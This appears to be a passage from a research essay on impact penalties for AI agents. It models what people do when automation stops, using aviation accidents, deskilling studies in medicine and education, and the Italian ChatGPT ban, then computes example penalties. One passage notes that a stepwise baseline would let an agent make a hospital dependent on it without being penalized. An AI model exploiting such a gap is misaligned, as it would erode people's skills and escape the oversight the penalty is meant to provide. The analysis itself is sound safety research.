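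Continued rolling would eventually have endangered the aircraft, which was also short of power. The crew had just chosen a slower cruising speed, so the autothrust had reduced power, and the disconnection locked it at that level. The engines were at 84% on the cockpit gauge, while level flight needed 95%. According to the BEA, an aircraft in that control law without enough thrust to hold its speed would eventually stall even if nobody moved the stick.

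The crew needed to hold the pitch and add thrust, so "hold pitch and thrust" is not quite the right advice for this flight. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed gives pilots a pitch and a power setting to use until they can sort out the instruments. The BEA doesn't calculate how the flight would have ended if the crew had used it, but the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. Had the crew kept the wings level, left the nose roughly where it was and added some power, they would very probably have had working instruments within about a minute, still close to 35,000 feet.

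This reverses the usual order of outcomes in an inaction rollout. In the highway examples, any takeover is better than an empty driver's seat. In a trimmed aircraft, an empty seat is nearly harmless for the first minute, and the main danger is a frightened pilot. The power reduction was routine and did no harm while the automation stayed on, but it left whoever took over with less margin.

### The autothrottle that was on but idle

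An alarm sounded when the automation on Air France 447 disconnected. On Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, part of the automation stayed switched on but stopped assisting the crew.

A Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot flying tried to descend faster by changing the autopilot mode, but the aircraft started to climb because the target altitude was still set above it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts power to hold a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't move the levers. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

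The speed was falling quickly, and at 500 feet it was 137 knots, the correct value. A pilot who glanced at it then would have seen nothing wrong. But the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew continued the landing, although Asiana's rules required them to abandon it.

At about 200 feet, they realised they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb in time. At the two descent rates just mentioned, losing 100 feet takes between five and nine seconds. AINonline (2014) reported that the aircraft had slowed to 103 knots three seconds before it hit the sea wall. Three of the 291 passengers died.

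Adding power was the right response, but it came too late because the captain expected the aircraft to do it by itself. The 777's autothrottle can "wake up" and add power if the speed gets too low. According to Informa Markets, the captain had seen this in simulator training and told investigators that he was "astonished" by it. AOPA, an association of private pilots, instead reports that he was surprised after the crash that the system had let the speed fall so far, but in both accounts he expected it to protect the aircraft.

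The protection would have turned the autothrottle back on if the pilots had disconnected it completely, but did not do so because the autothrottle was connected and in HOLD. The autothrottle would also have gone back to controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. According to an NTSB presentation, the crew did switch the flight directors, but never had both off at once.

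Boeing argued that the pilots' actions had led to the loss of speed control. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling and monitoring, but said that the system's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had also contributed. Board member Robert Sumwalt said that a pilot could work out the gap only by piecing the documents together.

A modeller who represents this system as "autothrottle off" will therefore simulate a safer aircraft than one whose autothrottle is on but doing nothing. The autothrottle's last command, idle power, stayed in force.

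### Why automation surprises people

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied how pilots work with cockpit computers, called events like these automation surprises. In an automation surprise, the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter drew on their own studies of pilots and on other researchers' surveys and incident data.

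Part of the explanation is that one control can do different things in different modes, and the automation can change mode without a direct instruction. The feedback is often weak, such as a few letters on a display that name the current mode without showing where it will take the aircraft. People also learn how the system works from ordinary flights, so their understanding has gaps in rare situations. None of these is dangerous by itself, but in a "going sour" accident, a small problem starts a series of mismatches between what the crew expects and what the automation does, each of which makes the next harder to catch.

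Asiana 214 fits this description closely, as does a less famous part of Air France 447. The flight director's crossbars show a pilot where to point the nose, and before the fault they were guiding the aircraft to hold 35,000 feet. After the airspeed readings failed, the bars vanished and reappeared several times. Twenty-one seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they came back in a different mode, directing a climb of 6,000 feet per minute and later one of 1,400. Neither copilot mentioned the change. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars, possibly believing that they would keep him at his cruising level.

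*Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes two competing explanations of automation surprises. One judges an individual's thinking against a norm, such as that the pilot should have read the mode display. The other treats understanding as something that people and machines build together, so that a surprise is a failure of the whole system. A model of how people respond to a handback depends on which explanation it adopts. If careless individuals cause surprises, better selection and monitoring should make them less frequent, but if the whole system causes them, a new crew will be surprised just as often.

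The BEA asked almost the same question in a form that a modeller could use, which was whether another crew would have responded in the same way. For much of the sequence, it concluded that they would have. Any crew would have been surprised by the disconnection. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings had also failed to use the procedure, and many had dismissed the stall warning as inconsistent with what else they saw. The investigators could not attribute the steady pull on the stick to crews in general. This supports the second explanation for most of the errors, but not for the pull on the stick, which did the most to cause the crash.

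### Startle, surprise and practice

Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, and her colleagues distinguish two reactions that accident reports tend to conflate. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, while surprise comes from a mismatch with what a person expected. According to Inside Science, lightning during a flight through a storm can startle pilots without surprising them, while an autopilot that suddenly shuts off can do both. Surprise can also come from something that fails to happen, such as an autothrottle that doesn't engage automatically. A surprised pilot still has to work out what is going on after any startle has passed.

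*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release, describes a study by Casner, Geven and Williams of how much expecting an emergency affects pilots' responses. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. The pilots met each emergency both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable one. They responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar form, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal between pilots.

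A proposed explanation is that pilots who know what is coming practise the response but don't practise recognising when to use it. The Air France copilots' training had this weakness. They had practised approaching a stall at about 10,000 feet, but they expected the warning and had the correct response ready. A few months before the accident they had also practised flying with unreliable airspeed, but without any of the fault messages that filled the screen during the accident.

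For a model of how people respond, the increase in the variety of pilots' actions matters as much as the fall in their average quality. A designer who measures takeovers in rehearsed exercises will see a narrow range of sensible actions and may conclude that harmful ones are rare.

Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested crews in a scenario much closer to Air France 447. Twenty two-pilot crews from a major US airline flew a simulated cruise in which the airspeed probes iced over, the automatic flight systems dropped out and a stall indication appeared briefly. Before the test, eleven crews received a briefing and an hour of practice with a short routine, and the other nine did not. In the routine, pilots set the pitch to the horizon, set power to 80%, levelled the wings, and only then analysed the problem. Examiners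 scored each crew from 1 (lost the aircraft) to 5, and a score of 3 met the US standard for airline pilots.

Jackman (2017) reports in *Training for Startle* that untrained crews averaged 2.67 (standard deviation 0.70) and trained crews 3.72 (standard deviation 0.65). The difference is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an hour of practice. How well a crew did depended most on whether it correctly identified the problem. Every crew recovered, even those that scored below the standard.

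Twenty more crews flew a low-altitude scenario in which a landing-gear warning interrupted their approach while fuel was running down. The gap was similar, at 2.60 for untrained crews and 3.70 for trained crews. Gillen did not test how long the benefit lasts, so a designer shouldn't assume that a crew trained last year will do as well as one trained that morning.

Gillen's routine works because it delays the diagnosis. He cites research suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, and a crew loses very little by flying a safe default for that long. The content of the training also seems to matter. In another simulator experiment, pilots trained on unpredictable and varied scenarios handled an unexpected situation better than pilots trained on predictable ones, although the two groups did not differ significantly in control tests.

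### The flights that landed

Accident reports are poor evidence of how often pilots respond wrongly, because investigators don't write long reports about crews who flew level for a minute and switched the autopilot back on. The BEA partly addressed this problem by collecting other cases.

The study covered 13 flights on which an A330 or A340 had missing or false airspeed readings in cruise and the autopilot disconnected. On one flight the false readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on Air France 447. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, the range of conditions in which they can fly safely. Apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, and every crew got the autopilot and autothrust back.

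They all managed this without applying the official procedure, and four crews didn't identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Ordinary caution kept them safe. They concentrated on flying, kept the nose near its cruising position or descended a little, and the readings came back. Doubting a stall warning, as many crews did in such events, does no harm if the aircraft isn't about to stall.

A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which the BEA left out of the 13 because it had no crew report, came closer to disaster. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. The crew responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The Air France copilot had also pulled back at first, but he responded to the stall warning by pulling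 back rather than pushing the nose down.

Separately, airlines told Airbus between February 2005 and March 2009 of 16 incidents in cruise that appeared to involve ice or water blocking at least two probes. The stall warning sounded in six of them, and Airbus linked three of those warnings to the crew's control inputs. The table again uses 95% Wilson intervals.

| Sample | Outcome | Count | 95% interval |
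|---|---|---|---|
| The BEA's 13 flights | Left the flight envelope | 0 of 13 | 0% to 23% |
| Airbus's 16 incidents | Crew input linked to a stall warning | 3 of 16 (19%) | 7% to 43% |
| Airbus's incidents plus Air France 447 | Aircraft lost | 1 of 17 (6%) | 1% to 27% |
| Gillen's high-altitude crews | Aircraft lost | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |

The third row comes closest to a rate of disaster, but it is probably too high. Investigators looked for these incidents because of the crash, so the count was certain to include at least one loss. Mild cases are also the most likely to go unreported. The BEA complains that crews often described incidents so imprecisely that the safety problem became clear only when someone analysed the recorded data. If airlines reported only one case in five, the true rate would be about 1% rather than 6%.

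The second row suggests that clumsy inputs are much more common than crashes, perhaps occurring in one takeover in five. That estimate is uncertain, because the BEA found only one warning caused by a distinct crew input in its 13 flights, and the two samples probably overlap. A control movement that sets off a warning in turbulence is also not necessarily a serious mistake. In the six incidents with stall warnings, the angle of attack never exceeded 4.5 degrees, whereas on Air France 447 it exceeded 40 degrees.

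None of this gives a rate for autopilot disconnections in general, which are far more common than unexpected handovers because pilots routinely switch the autopilot off to land. Air France alone was making about 350,000 flights a year. A pilot who chooses when to take over is prepared, so including those landings in the rate would make unexpected handovers look much safer than they are.

The selection objection is therefore a good reason not to treat Air France 447 as the typical result of a handover, but it isn't a reason to leave harmful takeovers out of the model. Airbus had classified the sudden loss of airspeed readings as "major", which is below the most severe categories, on the understanding that crews would train for it. Sixteen incidents without a crash seemed to support that classification, much as certification assumptions about pilots' responses later seemed sound for the Boeing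 737 MAX. But even if 5% of such incidents ended in a crash, there would be about a 44% chance of seeing none in 16.

### Wrong action as a separate outcome

Let w be the share of people who take over and then make matters worse. The chance of harm after a stop is then

P(harm) = π · h₀ + (1 − π) · [(1 − w) · h₁ + w · h₂]

where h₀ is the chance of harm if nobody acts, h₁ the chance if somebody responds sensibly and h₂ the chance if they respond badly. The late takeovers of the previous section belong in h₁, which rises as F(t) slows down.

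Suppose π is 10% and w is 5%. On a sharp bend, the car crashes if nobody acts or if the driver responds badly, but not if the driver responds sensibly, so h₀ = 1, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. The chance of harm is 14.5%, and it falls to 5% if everybody takes over. In the first minute after a disconnection in calm cruise, h₀ = 0, h₁ = 0 and, say, h₂ = 0.5. The chance of harm is then 2.25%, and it rises to 2.5% if everybody takes over. A louder alarm that lowers π therefore reduces the chance of harm on the bend. In calm cruise it slightly increases the chance of harm, unless it also helps people choose the right action.

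The Air France copilot's inputs were mostly in one direction, and a model of harmful responses should reproduce that pattern. Some simulated pilots could be given a false belief, such as that the aircraft is going too fast, and act on it until something changes their minds. This would be more realistic than adding random noise to a competent pilot's actions, because the noise would average out and the aircraft would stay at roughly the same height.

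Extra pilots help less than they would if their mistakes were independent, because the same conditions can affect all of them. If each of three pilots had an independent 20% chance of missing a mode change, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. On Asiana 214, all three missed it while looking at the same displays, and the NTSB cites fatigue, workload and reliance on automation for the crew as a whole. In the Air France cockpit, both copilots faced the same confusing alarms, as did the captain, who arrived without having seen how the trouble began.

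The cause of a stop also matters. Ice caused Air France 447 to lose both its autopilot and the airspeed readings its pilots needed to fly without it. Real systems often stop for reasons that also make the job harder for a person, so records of real handovers come disproportionately from difficult moments. In an impact penalty, the agent goes idle in the baseline whether or not anything is wrong. A value of w taken from the icing incidents would therefore be too high for a noop in clear air with every instrument working, but those incidents are the right place to start for a noop while the probes are icing over.

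## What people can still do after months of reliance

The Air France copilots had never trained in flying by hand at the altitude where the autopilot disconnected. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described this problem 26 years earlier, mainly with examples of operators monitoring automated industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then expect those operators to take over whenever the automation can't handle a situation. But people who only watch a process get no practice at controlling it.

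An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how much to adjust. A formerly experienced operator may therefore control the plant like a beginner, waiting to see what each adjustment does. If the output then looks wrong, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the adjustment.

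Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Those who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. When automation stops without warning, operators don't have that time, so even a fully practised one starts at a disadvantage.

### Two baselines that start out the same

On the day a system goes into service, it makes little difference whether its impact penalty compares outcomes with a world where it was never deployed or one where it switches off now, because both worlds have the same people with the same skills and tools. A year later, people in the switched-off world have missed a year of practice that they would have had if the system had never been deployed. Their employer may also have reassigned staff, such as the hospital clerk who used to draw up the rota, or thrown out the old equipment.

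The gap can grow even if nobody forgets anything. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. If a tenth of a plant's operators leave each year and their replacements have only ever watched it run, then after five years 59% of the staff will have controlled the plant by hand, and after ten years only 35% will have. If the plant had never been automated, all of the staff would have that experience.

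An initial inaction baseline that starts before deployment counts the skill people lose through reliance as part of the system's impact. A stepwise baseline starts each comparison with people as they are now, so skill they have already lost is missing from both futures and cancels out. An agent could make a hospital completely dependent on it over three years without ever being penalized for it. To prevent this, the model would have to track people's skills and count the tiny loss of practice that each step causes.

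Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She added that the automated systems that least often need human help may require the most investment in operator training. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Running it by hand probably left those operators better prepared for a breakdown.

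### Steady hands, wrong heading

Bainbridge gave reasons to expect people to lose skill, but no figures for how fast they lose it. Pilots are a good group to study because flying by hand needs both physical skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, and mental ones, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept most of their physical skills, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

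Airline pilots, though, keep flying while the automation does the work, and watching it might be enough practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

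The table shows how often the pilots made a significant error. They did the first three tasks without the autopilot or flight director, and the other five without the flight management computer.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Keeping within 10 knots of the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Keeping within 300 feet of the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 |
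| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final course to the runway | 4 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

The pilots missed seven speeds by hand, which is not much worse than the four of 48 they missed with all the automation on. Navigation was much harder, and only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. They could still operate the old equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next.

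Casner and colleagues also blocked the simulated airspeed probes, as ice had done on Air France 447, and disabled the messages that normally report instrument failures. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, which the Air France copilot had failed to do, but only five added power. Half the pilots triggered the warning no more than twice, and the others triggered it between four and 13 times.

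The experiment doesn't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they came to rely on automation, and there was no comparison group of pilots who had never relied on it. Some of the errors may also have come from the setting. The researchers chose an airport that most of the pilots had never flown to, and the copilot, who was working with the researchers, offered no advice.

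One result suggests that how people use the automation matters. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose more skill. But the study had only 16 pilots, and less able pilots may find it harder to keep their minds on the flight.

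A response model should therefore use separate numbers for different skills. After months of reliance, a simulated pilot should still be able to hold a heading accurately, but should sometimes choose the wrong one. The previous section's w, the share of people who take over and make matters worse, will be lower when a stop requires only steady flying than when it requires the pilot to work out where to go.

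### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards,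 they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, differences in patients and the season as possible explanations. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference to the result.

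The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without help a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI. The figures also fit the explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggest, which is that the doctors had become worse at working unaided, and that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors who had been using it.

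The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The smaller drop could be due to chance. The clinics that started with the highest rates fell the most, as regression to the mean would produce. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change.

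*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that found no lasting loss of skill after the AI was removed. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

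| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was gone differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is just below this range, but its own interval is wide, from 0.53 to 0.89, and the two studies counted different things.

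Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from it, but they were also gaining experience. Their average examination in the last phase came 17 months after their average examination in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

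Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection of polyps did not decline in the three years after AI arrived, and an editorial about their study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Pedersen and colleagues caution that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Most of the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at finding polyps comes from one study with an awkward design, but the evidence against a small effect is not strong either.

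Still, the Polish figures show how much the choice of baseline could matter. Suppose the AI caused the whole drop. Detection is 25.3% with the AI, and would be 22.4% if it switched off now or 28.4% if the clinics had never introduced it. The AI therefore appears helpful against the first baseline and harmful against the second. A truncated measure, which counts only losses, would give no penalty for detection under the first baseline and a penalty for 3.1 percentage points under the second.

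### Skills that people never learn

The pilots and the Polish doctors had learned their jobs before automation took over part of the work, but people who start with the automation may never learn the job.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only the usual materials, such as textbooks. In the practice sessions, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. When all three groups then took an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about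 as well as that group.

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the vast majority of students using GPT Base just asked it for the answer, and its answers were right only 51% of the time. A more accurate model would have given them fewer wrong answers to copy, but they still would not have practiced solving the problems.

This experiment comes closest to measuring the gap between the two baselines. The students without AI represent the never-deployed world, and the GPT Base students in the exam represent the world in which the system has just switched off. Because the researchers created the groups, the comparison avoids the Polish study's problem of different seasons and different patients. But the experiment measures a failure to learn over a few practice sessions, so it provides little evidence of how quickly an experienced worker forgets.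 It is more relevant to a trainee who has used a chatbot since their first day.

Training with AI doesn't always harm later performance. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with polyp-detecting AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. Only six doctors took part, and the researchers used existing records. The result may differ from GPT Base because a box around a polyp shows a trainee what to look for, while a finished answer lets a student skip the work. The good results with GPT Tutor fit this idea. A modeller should therefore ask what people do while the system is running, as well as how long they have used it.

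### When ChatGPT disappeared

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block began the next day and lasted until late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared users in Italy with users in Austria and France, following more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, but this figure counts only releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of making a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Their total activity didn't change significantly, and neither did any measure for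 users who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on either side of the ban. This time they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output. However, Italian users' chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or other task) on a given day fell by about a third.

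Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to record some output during the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty code that they couldn't easily correct, or that it had simply distracted them. However, "less experienced" here means having opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, which is a rough guide to programming skill.

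The ban does not show that programmers can do without AI, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. People could also get round the ban. Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three. Over the week, nearly 10% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network. Many employers prohibit such tools, but enough people may have used them to hide part of the ban's effect.

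ChatGPT was also only four months old, so its users had little time to forget how to work without it. The Italian results are therefore better evidence about how people replace a lost tool than about deskilling.

By 2026, many people had used chatbots at work for years, but the studies of outages are small and qualitative. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a four-day diary study of ten knowledge workers who had to do without the chatbots they often used at work. AI Productivity's *Researchers Studied What Happens When You Take ChatGPT Away* reports that the participants got stuck on tasks they had been completing smoothly with AI. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024, analyses Reddit discussions and describes users' dependence as both emotional and practical. People who post about an outage are probably the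 ones it bothered most. Diaries and forum posts can show where people get stuck, but not how much work they lose or how soon they catch up.

Even a measured drop in output during an outage doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost ability. If they expect the service back by the afternoon, they may put off the work until then.

### Drop, substitution and relearning

After a stop, people who have relied on a system may do worse than people who never had it. They can then close the gap by finding a substitute, such as another tool or a colleague, or by relearning the task. If L is how long they relied on the system and t is the time since it stopped, a simple model of the remaining gap is

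gap(L, t) = D(L) · [1 − S(t)] · [1 − R(t)]

D(L) is how much worse people perform immediately after the system stops than people who never had it. S(t) is the share of the affected work that a substitute has taken over by time t, and R(t) is the share of the lost skill that people have regained by then. D excludes the help the system was giving, because people in both baselines lack it.

| Part of the model | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
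|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop, D(L) | 17% lower exam scores in Turkey; detection down 6 points in Poland, with the cause in dispute | How the drop grows with the length of reliance |
| Substitution, S(t) | In Italy, searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day and faded over the next three | How much of the work the substitutes replaced |
| Relearning, R(t) | No rate; the Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after the AI was gone | How skill returns from day to day |

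None of these studies compared people who had relied on the same system for different lengths of time, so there is no measured curve for D(L). The Polish doctors had used AI for about three months, the pilots for most of their careers, and the students for a few practice sessions. A designer can't combine these results into a curve, because the tasks and measures differ.

The Norwegian trial comes closest to measuring relearning, but it combines all the examinations after the AI was gone into a single rate. A doctor who struggled for the first two weeks and then recovered could have the same average as one who never struggled. To estimate R(t), researchers would have to report results by the number of days or examinations since the stop.

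Aviation regulators have still had to limit how long pilots can go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. This fits the finding that mental skills fade faster. But these limits apply to people who have stopped flying altogether, while the airline pilots in the simulator were flying regularly.

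The modeller also shouldn't treat substitution and relearning as independent. Suppose an office performs 20% worse than it would have if it had never used a chatbot. If another chatbot takes over three quarters of the affected work within a week, the gap falls to 5%. But the staff don't practise the work it does, so if it fails six months later, the gap could return to 20% or more. A similar office with no substitute starts with the full 20% gap, but if its staff regain half of their remaining lost skill each month, the gap falls to 2.5% after three months. They are then much better prepared for the next time a chatbot stops working.

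The length of the rollout determines which of these processes matter. A driver can't relearn anything in the ten seconds before a crash, so only D(L) matters unless a passenger can grab the wheel. An office may find another chatbot within a day, but a hospital will take much longer to replace its rota clerk.

A substitute also has to keep working when the first system stops. Italy blocked ChatGPT but left its competitors running. If a cloud provider's failure stops several chatbots at once, S(t) will rise more slowly than it did in Italy. People will also all look for help at the same time, much as the stalled Waymos in San Francisco all waited for the same remote workers.

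## Computing an impact penalty with a model of human response

A designer who has estimates of π, F(t), w and the skill people have lost can put them into a baseline and compute a penalty. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is at least one recent proposal that already requires an explicit model of how people behave. It derives an AI system's policy from this model and a measure of how many goals people can attain, and describes the measure as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. An impact penalty needs a narrower model, covering only what people do once the agent stops.

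### From a stop to a number

The procedure starts from a full description of the stop: what the machine does, whether anything announces it, and who is there. Let B be the time within which somebody has to act to prevent harm. Four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Probability | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| No response | π | 13% |
| Wrong response | (1 − π) · w | 0% |
| Late response | (1 − π) · (1 − w) · (1 − F(B)) | 15% |
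| Adequate response | (1 − π) · (1 − w) · F(B) | 72% |

The illustration uses the results from the Swedish test track, where 28% of drivers crashed, and sets w to zero for simplicity. If 5% of the people who took over made matters worse, the share of adequate responses would fall to about 68%. The formulas also assume that people who do the wrong thing act as fast as everyone else.

The designer then simulates the response:

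1. Draw a simulated person, with a given level of attention, speed of response and remaining skill.
2. Run one rollout from the state after the agent's action and another from the state after a noop, with the same person in both.
3. Compute the value of each rollout and apply the deviation measure to the difference.
4. Repeat with many simulated people, average the penalties and multiply by β.

Using the same person in both rollouts matters a great deal. If the designer draws a new person for each, one rollout may contain an attentive driver and the other a driver who never looks up, so the outcomes can differ even when the agent does nothing in both. With a 28% failure rate, the baseline driver copes while the other crashes in 0.72 × 0.28, or about 20%, of pairs. If a crash is worth 0 and a safe trip 1, a truncated measure penalizes the agent by 0.20 on average for doing nothing, and drawing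 more people doesn't reduce that error. Wainwright and Eckersley had a milder problem in SafeLife, where two do-nothing runs with random elements differed by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells. Their error shrinks as the sample grows, because they average each run before comparing.

The procedure can also measure the harm in the earlier example of an agent that accelerates towards a bend and then goes idle. Suppose 28% of drivers would fail to save the slower car and 50% would fail to save the faster one. If everyone who fails at the lower speed also fails at the higher speed, the acceleration causes a crash for 22% of drivers, so the penalty is 0.22. Assuming either helpless or perfect drivers would give a penalty of zero.

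Calculating the penalty this way takes a lot of computation. A 20-minute trip at ten steps a second has 12,000 steps. With 100 simulated drivers and two 19-second rollouts for each, the designer has to simulate 456 million steps to evaluate one action at every step of the trip. It would take less computation to calculate penalties beforehand for typical situations and let the agent look them up.

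### A worked example

In this example, safe lane-keeping has an illustrative value of 1 and a crash has a value of 0. The agent can also make a harmful manoeuvre worth 0.6, such as cutting into the next lane and scraping another car. In the rollout after its action, the agent keeps driving, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. In the baseline rollout, it goes idle and whoever is in the car responds.

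The idle baseline is worth 0 if people do nothing, 1 if they take over perfectly, and 0.72 on average if 28% fail.

| Assumed response | Baseline value | Absolute penalty, safe driving | Absolute penalty, harmful manoeuvre | Truncated penalty, harmful manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Everybody takes over perfectly | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 28% fail, outcomes averaged first | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
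| 28% fail, penalties averaged | 1 or 0 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

A truncated measure never penalizes safe driving here, because no baseline is worth more than 1.

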